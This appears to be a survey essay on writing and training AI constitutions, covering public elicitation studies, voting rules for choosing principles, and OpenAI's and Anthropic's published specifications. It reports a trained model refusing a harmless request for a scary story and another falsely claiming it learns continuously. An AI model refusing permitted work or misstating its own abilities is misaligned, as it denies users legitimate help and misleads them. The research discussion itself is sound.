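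Even a single principle can mean different things to different readers. Clifford and colleagues found that when two language models applied the same principle to the same pair of responses, and both considered it relevant, they agreed on the better response about 73% of the time. A model agreed with its own earlier answer about 81% of the time. A language model that read the whole list of principles agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles 73% of the time. Clearer wording raised agreement with the vote to 78% but did little for agreement between models. A clinic that switches models may therefore change its policy on discretion without changing the wording.

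Lawyers have long dealt with rules that don't settle every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a language model to a judge, who reads the rules together with precedents (earlier decisions that guide later ones). Sometimes several readings fit the precedents equally well, and the judge must choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle.

The clinic could easily end up in this position. Suppose it has decided that a doctor prescribing painkillers may see Ana's remark about drinking, but a physiotherapist treating her knee may not. Two rules fit both decisions. One allows only prescribers to see such remarks, and the other allows anyone whose treatment could be affected by drinking. Then a physiotherapist treats Ana for repeated falls. The first rule hides the remark and the second reveals it. The written principle, "Leave out sensitive details that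 the reader does not need", doesn't settle whether this physiotherapist needs it.

Caputo connects two theories of law with two ways of training a model. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that judges should interpret the law in light of the principles that best justify it, which resembles training from a constitution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that judges often reason by analogy between cases, and that people can agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, most of the clinic's patients might agree about the physiotherapist and the falls, even though they may never agree on what privacy means. Sunstein's account resembles case-based alignment, in which developers give a model decided cases to reason from.

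Worked cases are a good way to clarify vague principles, and scenario methods already produce them. However, they take time to collect, and someone still has to use discretion to decide which earlier case a new one resembles. Annotation also lacks the safeguards that apply to judges. As Buyl and colleagues point out, legal precedents build up slowly and can be reviewed and corrected, whereas a training process can copy an annotator's unexplained choice into millions of conversations. They want developers to publish figures on how annotators use their discretion. The clinic could go further and let patients challenge a decision, but it would have to pay people to hear the challenges.

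### Choosing the principles by vote

A principle must be selected for a constitution before anyone can interpret it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest treating this selection as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values and the winning set is the constitution. They object that Collective Constitutional AI gave no formal guarantees about whose values would be included.

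Suppose 100 patients vote on which ten principles the clinic should adopt, and each can approve as many as she likes. Seventy approve the same ten principles about accuracy and speed, and the other 30 approve only three principles about discretion. If the clinic adopts the ten principles with the most approvals, all ten will be about accuracy and speed, and 30% of patients will get nothing they voted for.

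Proportional representation would give the 30 patients three of the ten places. The fair share is easy to work out when voters fall into two blocs, but real groups overlap, so the guarantee has to cover groups that nobody has defined in advance. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes such a guarantee. With n voters and k places, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate must include at least one voter who approves a winner. In the clinic, this covers any ten patients who agree on a principle. A stronger version guarantees that any group ℓ times as large whose members agree on ℓ candidates includes at least one voter who approves at least ℓ winners.

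Proportional approval voting meets both standards. It gives each voter 1 point for the first winner she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and chooses the set with the highest total. An eighth principle about accuracy or speed would add 70/8, or 8.75 points, while a third principle about discretion adds 30/3, or 10, so the majority gets seven places and the minority gets three. Finding the best set can take too much computation when there are many candidates, and Aziz and colleagues show that a common shortcut can violate even the weaker standard. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) offers a faster rule that meets the stronger standard.

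The voters still depend on whoever wrote the candidate statements. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), a language model could write new statements as well as choose among existing ones, and the process reduced 100 people's free-text opinions to five representative statements. This can uncover common ground that no participant put into words, but the guarantee now depends on the model. The follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a version of the guarantee that weakens as the model's errors grow.

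Approving principles one by one also assumes that people judge a list by its parts. When Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two constitutions of ten principles each, 40 preferred the same one for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated the principles separately, and their support for the two sets did not differ significantly. A final vote on whole lists would help, but people could vote on only a few of the about 30 million possible lists of ten principles chosen from 30.

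A group with a place on the list can still face a principle it finds intolerable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, point out that counting approvals can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from a united minority that ranks an option near the bottom. They adapt the older idea of a proportional veto. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the share of options they all prefer to it is larger than the share of voters outside the group. With ten options, 30 like-minded patients out of 100 could block the two they like least, even if the other 70 approved of both.

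This is a more demanding test than a value dam, which a few strong objectors can trigger. In a survey of 1,000, the 40 patients with a drinking problem could block an option only if there were at least 26 options. Whoever draws up the list can also manipulate the veto. If the clinic added five absurd options that everyone ranked last, the 30 patients would use up their veto on those and could no longer block the principle they objected to. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a group's power to block an option depends on how many voters approve of that option, as a compromise between minority protection and majority support.

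None of these rules helps a patient who is the only one to notice something important. When 100 voters choose ten principles, a group of fewer than ten voters has no claim to one, however good its reasons. If votes alone had decided, shortness of breath might never have reached the lung disease app's board.

Even a fairly chosen list of principles can lose its balance in training. Suppose the clinic adopts the seven principles about accuracy and speed and the three about discretion, and follows the original constitutional method, in which a feedback model draws one principle at random for each comparison. Where the seven favour keeping a remark and the three favour omitting it, 70% of the labels will favour keeping it. If the model was equally likely to keep or omit the remark before training, and β is 0.1, the trained model is 4,780 times as likely to keep it as to omit it, so the three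 principles have almost no effect on the choice.

The outcome is very different if the seven principles are neutral. The feedback model then labels at random whenever it draws one of them, so about half of those labels favour omission. All the labels from the other three principles also favour it, which brings the total to 65%, and the odds that the trained model omits the remark are nearly 500 to 1. Patients who care about discretion would therefore get almost everything they want when the majority's principles don't bear on the matter, but almost nothing when those principles conflict with discretion.

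## Experiments that build principles from people's input and train on them

The calculations for the clinic started from a finished list of principles. Since 2023, researchers have drawn up such lists from what members of the public said, and at least three teams have then trained language models on them. Most of these experiments compare one whole list with another, so they provide more evidence about how a list is put together than about how any single value affects training.

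### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it, which they believe nobody had done before. The sample was meant to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. It included only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced many off-topic answers.

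Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. After 30 votes, they could add a statement of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers asked for general rules and gave no scenarios. Huang and colleagues later suggested that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped people connect abstract rules to results.

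The researchers started the vote with 21 statements as examples of what people could submit, seven of them from the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude. Huang and colleagues doubt that these statements affected the outcome, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them. Yet at least nine of the 21 are recognisable in the final list, including five of the seven from Anthropic's constitution. The vote is evidence that people endorse those principles, but not that they would have raised them themselves.

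The statements then went through three rounds of editing.

| Step | What the researchers did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that a constitution could not fulfil | 275 statements |
| Selection | Kept the statements with the broadest agreement | 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | Combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two responses | 75 principles |

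Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements. Some of these removals were unavoidable. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to report illegal activity, which a chatbot can't learn to do from a list of principles.

For the selection, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement then received a score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

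The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 86% of each group would score 0.74 and make the list. A statement supported by 98% of one group and 72% of the other would score 0.71 and miss it, although its average support is almost the same. Multiplying the shares protects each group from being outvoted by the other. It does little for concerns that most people have never thought about, because passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it. A patient's wish to keep her drinking out of other specialists' notes would need support from roughly 85% of each group to make the list.

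The researchers based the cut-off on the 95 distinct ideas they had counted in Anthropic's constitution, not on the votes, because they knew that training worked with a document of that size. Half of all statements scored 0.70 or more, so a slightly longer list would have included others.

Merging similar statements removed information about how often people had raised an idea. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles, and three about people with disabilities became one. The researchers didn't want to give an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But several people independently proposing the same idea may be a sign of how much it matters. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, the team acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better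 and says it isn't sure it struck the right balance.

Rewording could also change what a statement was about. "AI should be respectful" keeps most of its meaning when reworded as an instruction to choose the most respectful response. But someone who wrote that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities may have been thinking of screen readers or voice control, which a judge can't assess by comparing two pieces of text.

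### Interviews about particular situations

Klingefjord and colleagues cite one of the 75 principles, to choose the response with "the most good qualities", as an example of how voting favours statements too vague to guide a model. Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a particular situation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

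A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the person had acted on the value, or about someone they admired for it. The interview continued until the chatbot could fill in a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants could edit their card, and 97% ended up with one.

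The list on each card separates values that go by the same name. For example, two of the sample cards could both come from someone who says they value honesty, but a model could follow either without following the other. One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. The other is about noticing how one's words could be misunderstood and inviting the other person's view.

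Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were wiser, to decide which card should guide a reply. They counted one value as wiser than another if it clarified what was important about the other or balanced it with something else that matters. Each participant read three stories written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

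The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows already point to. This could help the values of people with relevant experience rank higher. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a plain count of votes. A vote with a high threshold might have excluded it. But this is one value on one question, and it came up in only 22% of those 60 interviews.

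About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. These ratings were higher than for two Polis votes that the researchers ran for comparison. One of those votes used the abortion question, so it could have shown whether interviews and voting bring out different values, but the published comparison covers only how participants felt about the process.

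The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no test in which people read about the same two values in the opposite order. If readers would have agreed just as readily that the reverse change was wise, the arrows would mostly measure how persuasive the stories were. The researchers found only one small cycle in the graph and take this as a sign of coherence, but GPT-4's stories may simply have favored some values over others in a consistent order.

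Participants saw a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and chose which ones it would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The similar percentages could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any situation, like the generic answers that participants in the study of the chatbot Day partly recognised as their own.

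The experiment did not include training a model. The paper shows GPT-4 picking suitable cards during a conversation with one of the researchers, and reports that training on a larger graph was under way. The experiment therefore shows in unusual detail how a scenario leads to a written value, but provides no evidence about labels, rewards or trained behaviour.

### Principles inferred from labels and reasons

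Developers can also infer principles from preference labels they already have. In Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, a language model suggests principles that could explain each choice. Software then groups similar principles, picks one at random from each group, and scores those principles by how well they predict the labels.

Grounded Constitutional AI, which Bell and colleagues introduced in January 2026, replaces some of this guesswork with people's own words. Half of its principles come from the reasons annotators gave for their labels, and half from the wishes about AI behaviour that people expressed in the PRISM survey. Bell and colleagues wanted both because annotators seldom mention fairness or safety in their reasons. Words related to tone were also rarer in the reasons than in the survey statements (3.6% against 25.5%). Of the six themes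 they counted, only directness was more common in the reasons (14.2% against 8.3%). These keyword counts are crude, since the list for tone includes "kind", which would also match a phrase like "this kind of answer".

The method scores each principle drawn from the annotators' reasons on the labelled pairs:

score = correct predictions / (pairs to which the principle is relevant + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator stops a principle from getting a perfect score after one correct prediction, but it also lowers scores most for values that rarely come up. Suppose a principle about discretion is relevant to 10 pairs and predicts the judges' choices in all of them, while one about step-by-step instructions is relevant to 200 pairs and predicts 140. The discretion principle scores 10/19, or 0.53. The instructions principle scores higher, at 140/209, or 0.67, even though judges followed it only 70%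 of the time.

The survey statements have no labels to predict. The method's grouping is designed to represent people with different values fairly, but the method then keeps the groups whose statements are closest in meaning. This favours values that people express in similar terms. One survey participant quoted in the paper put user privacy first, but privacy is not among the ten principles in the finished constitution. Those principles include being impartial and friendly and not giving false or harmful information.

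For comparison, Bell and colleagues applied the inverse method to the same labels. All ten principles it produced were about answering clearly, politely and in detail, and none mentioned harm or truth. Of the 51 people who compared the two full lists, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use. Forty-three considered it better grounded in morality, and two said the same of the other list.

Among the 50 people who rated principles separately, the two sets clearly differed only on fairness, where the inverse principles scored 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08. "Directly answer the user's specific request" scored 4.8 for fairness, while the principle about acting impartially and without bias scored 3.8. Only about 15 people rated each principle, so the individual scores are rough. Perhaps people found it easier to call a rule fair when it didn't touch on anything contested.

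The two results are compatible, because a person who sees only one principle cannot tell what the rest of the list lacks. For example, ten rules about style can each be sensible, but the set looks worse once someone notices that it has no rule against harmful information.

### Whether the lists contained omitted values

Unlike most elicitation studies, the Polis experiment has a record of the developer's values from before anyone asked the public. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the 75 public principles next to the 58 that Anthropic's staff had written, and estimates that about half of the concepts overlap. Compared with Anthropic's list, the public list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes good behaviour to encourage rather than bad behaviour to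 avoid.

The overlap probably overstates how much the public independently agreed with Anthropic. One example of a shared principle, about freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, is almost word for word a seed statement that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's list.

The differences may be exaggerated too. Anthropic used its constitution to make the model harmless, and used labels from people to make it helpful. The company may therefore still have planned for creativity and easily understandable answers, even if the constitution leaves them out. Accessibility is more likely to be an omitted value, although Anthropic's principles against discrimination cover part of it.

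Four of Anthropic's principles concerned people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. The public list has no principle about respecting non-Western perspectives, even though the researchers offered a seed statement on it. Everyone who voted lived in the United States, while people in many other countries use chatbots. A public process can lose values if some of the people affected have no vote.

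Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues compared their results with a developer's own plan. The grounded constitution contained values that the inverse constitution lacked, but the inverse one came from an algorithm rather than from developers who had thought about what could go wrong.

### What changed after training

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small, fast version of Claude at the time. Apart from the principles, the researchers used the same training data, settings and random seeds for both. People then chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

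| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable and helpful. The standard model's lead of 22 Elo points means people would prefer its responses about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, while the earlier blog post reported no significant difference. The paper is also inconsistent about what the score measures, labeling it "harmfulness" in the table and harmlessness in the text.

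The models differed most clearly in bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people, sometimes without enough information to answer. The public model was less biased in all nine social categories, especially disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about people with disabilities may explain the larger difference there.

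That principle probably had few chances to influence the model. One principle was drawn at random for each comparison, so it would have come up in about one in 75 comparisons. Both models also used the same prompts, which were meant to provoke harmful answers, so few of them probably concerned disability. Anthropic concedes that reusing the prompts was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to them. The public list also had several principles about equality and impartiality, which could more easily explain an improvement in all nine categories.

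The two lists differed in length, wording and repetition as well as content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of content. With only one model per list, it is also unclear how much the bias scores would vary across training runs with different random seeds.

Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. This kind of test is a poor measure of whether a model follows the public's principles, because people who want an impartial chatbot are not asking it to share their politics.

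Nobody voted on how to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, and the constitution didn't cover it, so the developers had to decide. Their decision had a large effect on behaviour. Early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for their harmful earlier responses, because the data for fitting the reward contained too many examples about harmlessness. The developers corrected this by giving those examples less weight.

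Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each of their two lists, starting from Mistral 7B, an open model. Each model criticised and revised its own answers, then went through direct preference optimisation with labels from GPT-4.1 mini. The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, with 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU and 42.3% and 42.7% on BBQ. The researchers then read each model's answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

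| Researchers' code | Grounded list | Inverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Steering the user away from harm | 75% | 37% |
| Appeals to ethics | 42% | 16% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

The gap in harmful suggestions is 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so chance in the choice of the 100 prompts is unlikely to explain it. From the benchmarks alone, the team would have concluded that the constitution made no difference.

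How the researchers coded the answers is a bigger concern. Two people coded an initial sample, but one person coded each remaining answer, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which model had written it. The category for harmful suggestions was also broad. When a prompt requested a fake news article about Samsung, the model with the inverse list described a rumour about a waterproof phone and explained at length that it was false. The researchers coded this as both a harmful suggestion and misinformation. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result may not hold for other kinds of request.

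Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that people's input improved on what developers would have written. The inverse list had no principle about harm, which almost any developer would have included, and a model trained on a list with such a principle was safer. The grounded method also made several changes at once. It added the annotators' reasons and the survey data, and it grouped and summarised principles differently. If Bell and colleagues had also trained a model on five inverse principles and five from the survey, they could have seen whether the annotators' reasons contributed anything.

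### Values from a national survey

*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to adapt models to a whole country. In Sri Lanka, 205 volunteers answered an online questionnaire in Sinhala, Tamil or English. It covered 51 candidate values through direct questions and scenarios. The candidates came from international surveys and language models' suggestions, so participants could endorse values but not add any. The researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of the participants endorsed. With 205 people, the margin of error at the paper's confidence level of 85% is about five percentage points even for a random sample, so a different sample might have changed which values near the threshold were kept.

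OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched news articles to the 40 values and turned the articles into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. The researchers machine-translated these into Sinhala and trained open models to imitate the explanations, without using preference labels or a reward model. Since every explanation supports its value, the training data contains no cases where two values conflict.

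The test had 1,000 questions in both languages. Each presented two statements, and the model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, assuming that invalid answers counted as wrong.

| Model | Correct, before and after training | Invalid answers, before and after | Correct among valid answers |
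|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 61.0% → 86.3% | 18.2% → 0% | 75% → 86% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 64.5% → 73.6% | 13.8% → 1.2% | 75% → 75% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.4% → 56.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73% → 57% |

The larger Qwen model seems to have improved only by learning to answer in the required format. The smaller one also made better choices, but the training data included 50,000 general Sinhala instructions unrelated to the survey. Muthugala and colleagues report no model trained on those instructions alone, so some of the gain may come from better Sinhala.

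After training, Aya got much worse at the questions but wrote the best English explanations of the models tested. Muthugala and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two tasks and to training settings that didn't suit the model. Aya could explain a value well without choosing in line with it, much like the model that endorsed its shipping charter in conversation but didn't follow it when assigning ships.

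Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without this training, and prompting models to judge by Sri Lankan rather than universal values made little difference. The list also includes widely shared values such as health and generosity, so the test may measure general judgement and command of Sinhala more than anything specific to Sri Lanka. Tamil speakers took part in the survey and their answers influenced the models, but there is no Tamil training data and no Tamil test.

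### Following one principle into an answer

A constitution can change a model's average behaviour even if many of its principles have no effect. Huang and colleagues looked for the effects of individual principles. Two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts that the models might answer differently. In the most convincing example, a user remarked that the weather was "squirbly". The public model asked what the word meant, as its principle about seeking clarification required. The standard model said that it didn't know the word or the weather, and didn't ask for clarification.

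Other examples suggest that a model can learn a principle in a different sense from the one intended. One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public principles replied that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model explained, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't grow with experience. Huang and colleagues present the first answer as in line with the principle. But whoever proposed the principle presumably wanted an AI that actually improves rather than one that claims to, and the answer is hard to reconcile with the many principles about truthfulness.

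Another principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. The original statement may have expressed a fear of AI itself, but when it is used as a rule for comparing two texts, it penalizes horror fiction.

A third principle is against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. When asked whether it agreed, the public model responded that accuracy should be a high priority, but that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency. Huang and colleagues count this as agreement, though the second half of the response is an argument against the principle. The principle also began as one of the researchers' seed statements, so even unqualified agreement would have been weak evidence of the public's influence.

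These are single answers to hand-picked prompts, so they can't show how often a principle has an effect. Bell and colleagues' BBQ results give a rough measure for one principle. Their grounded list told the model to act impartially and without bias, and an impartial model should say when a BBQ question gives too little information to answer. The model with the grounded list did this 7.9% of the time and the one with the inverse list 7.4%, so the principle had almost no effect on this test. A seven-billion-parameter model may be too weak to apply such an abstract rule to a multiple-choice question.

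Their sample answers also show that an answer that fits a principle may not result from it. Asked for a fake story to ruin an actress's reputation, the model with the grounded list declined and explained why spreading false information was wrong. This fits the principle about false or harmful information, but the model with the inverse list gave the same answer, word for word. The instructions for revising answers had required both models to refuse unsafe requests, whichever constitution they were using.

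Muthugala and colleagues report results by value, ranging from 75% correct for determination to 54% for morality. These figures are averages over all the models in the study, most of which had no training on the survey's values, so they show which questions were hard but not whether training on examples about a value helped a model answer questions about it.

To measure the effect of its rule about sensitive details, the clinic could train one model with the rule and one without it, then have judges check the notes without knowing which model wrote them. If the rule raised the share of notes that omit an irrelevant remark from 30% to 40%, the clinic would need about 350 notes from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would also need training prompts that involve sensitive remarks. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much two models differ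 by chance.

Doing this for each of 75 principles would take at least 76 training runs. That is feasible with small models like those that Bell and colleagues and Muthugala and colleagues used, but a small model may not follow a principle that a larger one would. Researchers could reduce the number of runs by removing related principles together, such as all those about impartiality, and splitting up only the groups whose removal changes the model's behaviour.

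## Published model specifications and tests of deployed models

The training experiments used research models. For the models that most people use, developers publish a specification but keep nearly all the training data private. Outsiders can read the principles and test the behaviour, but they can't inspect the labels and rewards that link the two.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what they thought of the behaviour prescribed by its specification, the Model Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

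Participants each reviewed between five and 20 invented prompts, without reading the Spec itself. The prompts covered subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, and each came with four possible responses. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to cover a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored ready-made grading criteria and wrote their own.

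To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the document and rank the same responses according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, a participant and the model ordered about five of the six pairs the same way, compared with three expected by chance.

The Spec may not fully explain the ranking model's agreement with participants. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so it might have agreed with participants quite often even without the Spec. Comparing the model's rankings with and without the Spec would show how much the document adds.

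Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

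OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including clearer wording for passages that participants had disagreed with only because they were unclear. It postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, and postponed a change on erotica for adults. Its reasons have some merit, because participants judged one conversation at a time, and a single conversation doesn't reveal the danger of a model persuading millions of voters individually. Participants also didn't weigh erotica against children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

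OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, many of which users can already change themselves, and the least over rules that nobody can override.

Unlike most elicitation studies, the consultation had a record of the developer's own planning, but it was poorly suited to finding omitted values. OpenAI had picked the prompts because they related to the Spec. If the Spec didn't address a concern, the ranking model still produced a ranking, so the gap could be mistaken for agreement. Omitted values are more likely to appear in the criteria that participants wrote themselves. OpenAI has published the data, so researchers could check those criteria against the Spec as it stood in August 2025. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant,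 which it lists as a limitation of the study.

### The reorganisation around five values

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm that could threaten its licence to operate. On 29 October 2026 it published a version organised around five values. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

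Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation covers firm safety limits and the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- Honesty and transparency apply to what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency means leaving people better able to make sense of things and to run their own lives.
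- Care means considering the situation of everyone whom the model's work affects, keeping to social and professional norms, and producing reliable work.

In the clinic, faithfulness to intent mostly protects the doctor, who gives the instructions. Ana doesn't write to the model, so her wish for discretion has to be covered by care or harm minimisation. The five headings don't specify what the model should do if the doctor wants a complete note.

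Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in substance, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority much as before. But OpenAI had cut most of its guidance on style, along with the separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Evidently, a value can be dropped from a specification because an editor misclassifies it. Outsiders could notice this removal because OpenAI publishes each version.

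OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that almost any principle would support, so a reader, or a model in training, can't learn from them what to do in a hard case. The clinic would have the same problem if it illustrated its rule on sensitive details with a note sent to Ana's employer by mistake. A physiotherapist treating her for repeated falls would be a more useful example, because reasonable people disagree about that case.

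One new passage bears on whether to trust people's first answers or their considered ones. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. This protects people from a model that claims to know their real values. It helps less with someone like Ana, whom nobody consults when the model writes the note.

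Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. The company is exploring new training methods for the five values and has promised to share results later.

### Claude's constitution and its advisers

Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the content of its 84-page constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's writers, compares it in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* to a guide for raising the model, more than a law for it to obey. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's mainline production models, so its values needn't hold for research models or models the company uses internally.

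While writing the constitution, Anthropic asked people from various fields and traditions for comments. According to *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), it later held discussions with people from over 15 groups, some religious and some cross-cultural, among them clergy, academics and specialists in ethics, and planned to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. Anthropic hopes the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. The account does not mention any passage of the constitution that changed as a result.

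Anthropic wanted advisers who had thought hard about good character, and these have, but they are a different group from the people a model affects. A theologian may be able to teach a developer a great deal about conscience without knowing that patients dread a physiotherapist reading about their marriages. In the earlier public vote that produced the constitution with 75 principles, Anthropic consulted ordinary Americans but gave them no situations to consider.

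One conversation did lead to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had described how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, so Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

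The researchers are still working out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. They could test this by comparing the reminder tool with one that returns a neutral sentence of the same length. Either way, the scholars contributed a way to act on values that Claude's developers had already chosen, which is useful but isn't evidence that the developers left a value out.

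### Living constitutions for a public model

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a more open procedure for sovereign models, which a country develops for its own public use. Their example is Denmark. They worry that without its own constitution, such a model would take on the norms of the big foreign companies.

The work begins with a draft constitution based on existing sources. For Denmark, these include a 2016 survey in which 300,000 people put the welfare society, freedom and trust at the top of their values. Beltoft and colleagues also recommend the ethical codes of doctors, journalists and social workers, who have dealt with many of the same problems for decades. Danish and European law sets the minimum standard for the constitution. Citizens then propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens decides.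 After training and testing a model, the committee revises the text and repeats the process. Each provision carries a record of who proposed it and why.

The committee doesn't have to settle every disagreement. It gives each provision one of three labels:

| Label | When it applies | A possible example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Deliberation ends without serious objection | The notes must be accurate |
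| Contested | Informed people still disagree, and the disagreement follows social position | Main text: prescribers see remarks about alcohol. Minority text: only the patient's own doctor does |
| Underdetermined | The constitution deliberately leaves the matter for later | Which country's privacy law applies when a patient is treated abroad |

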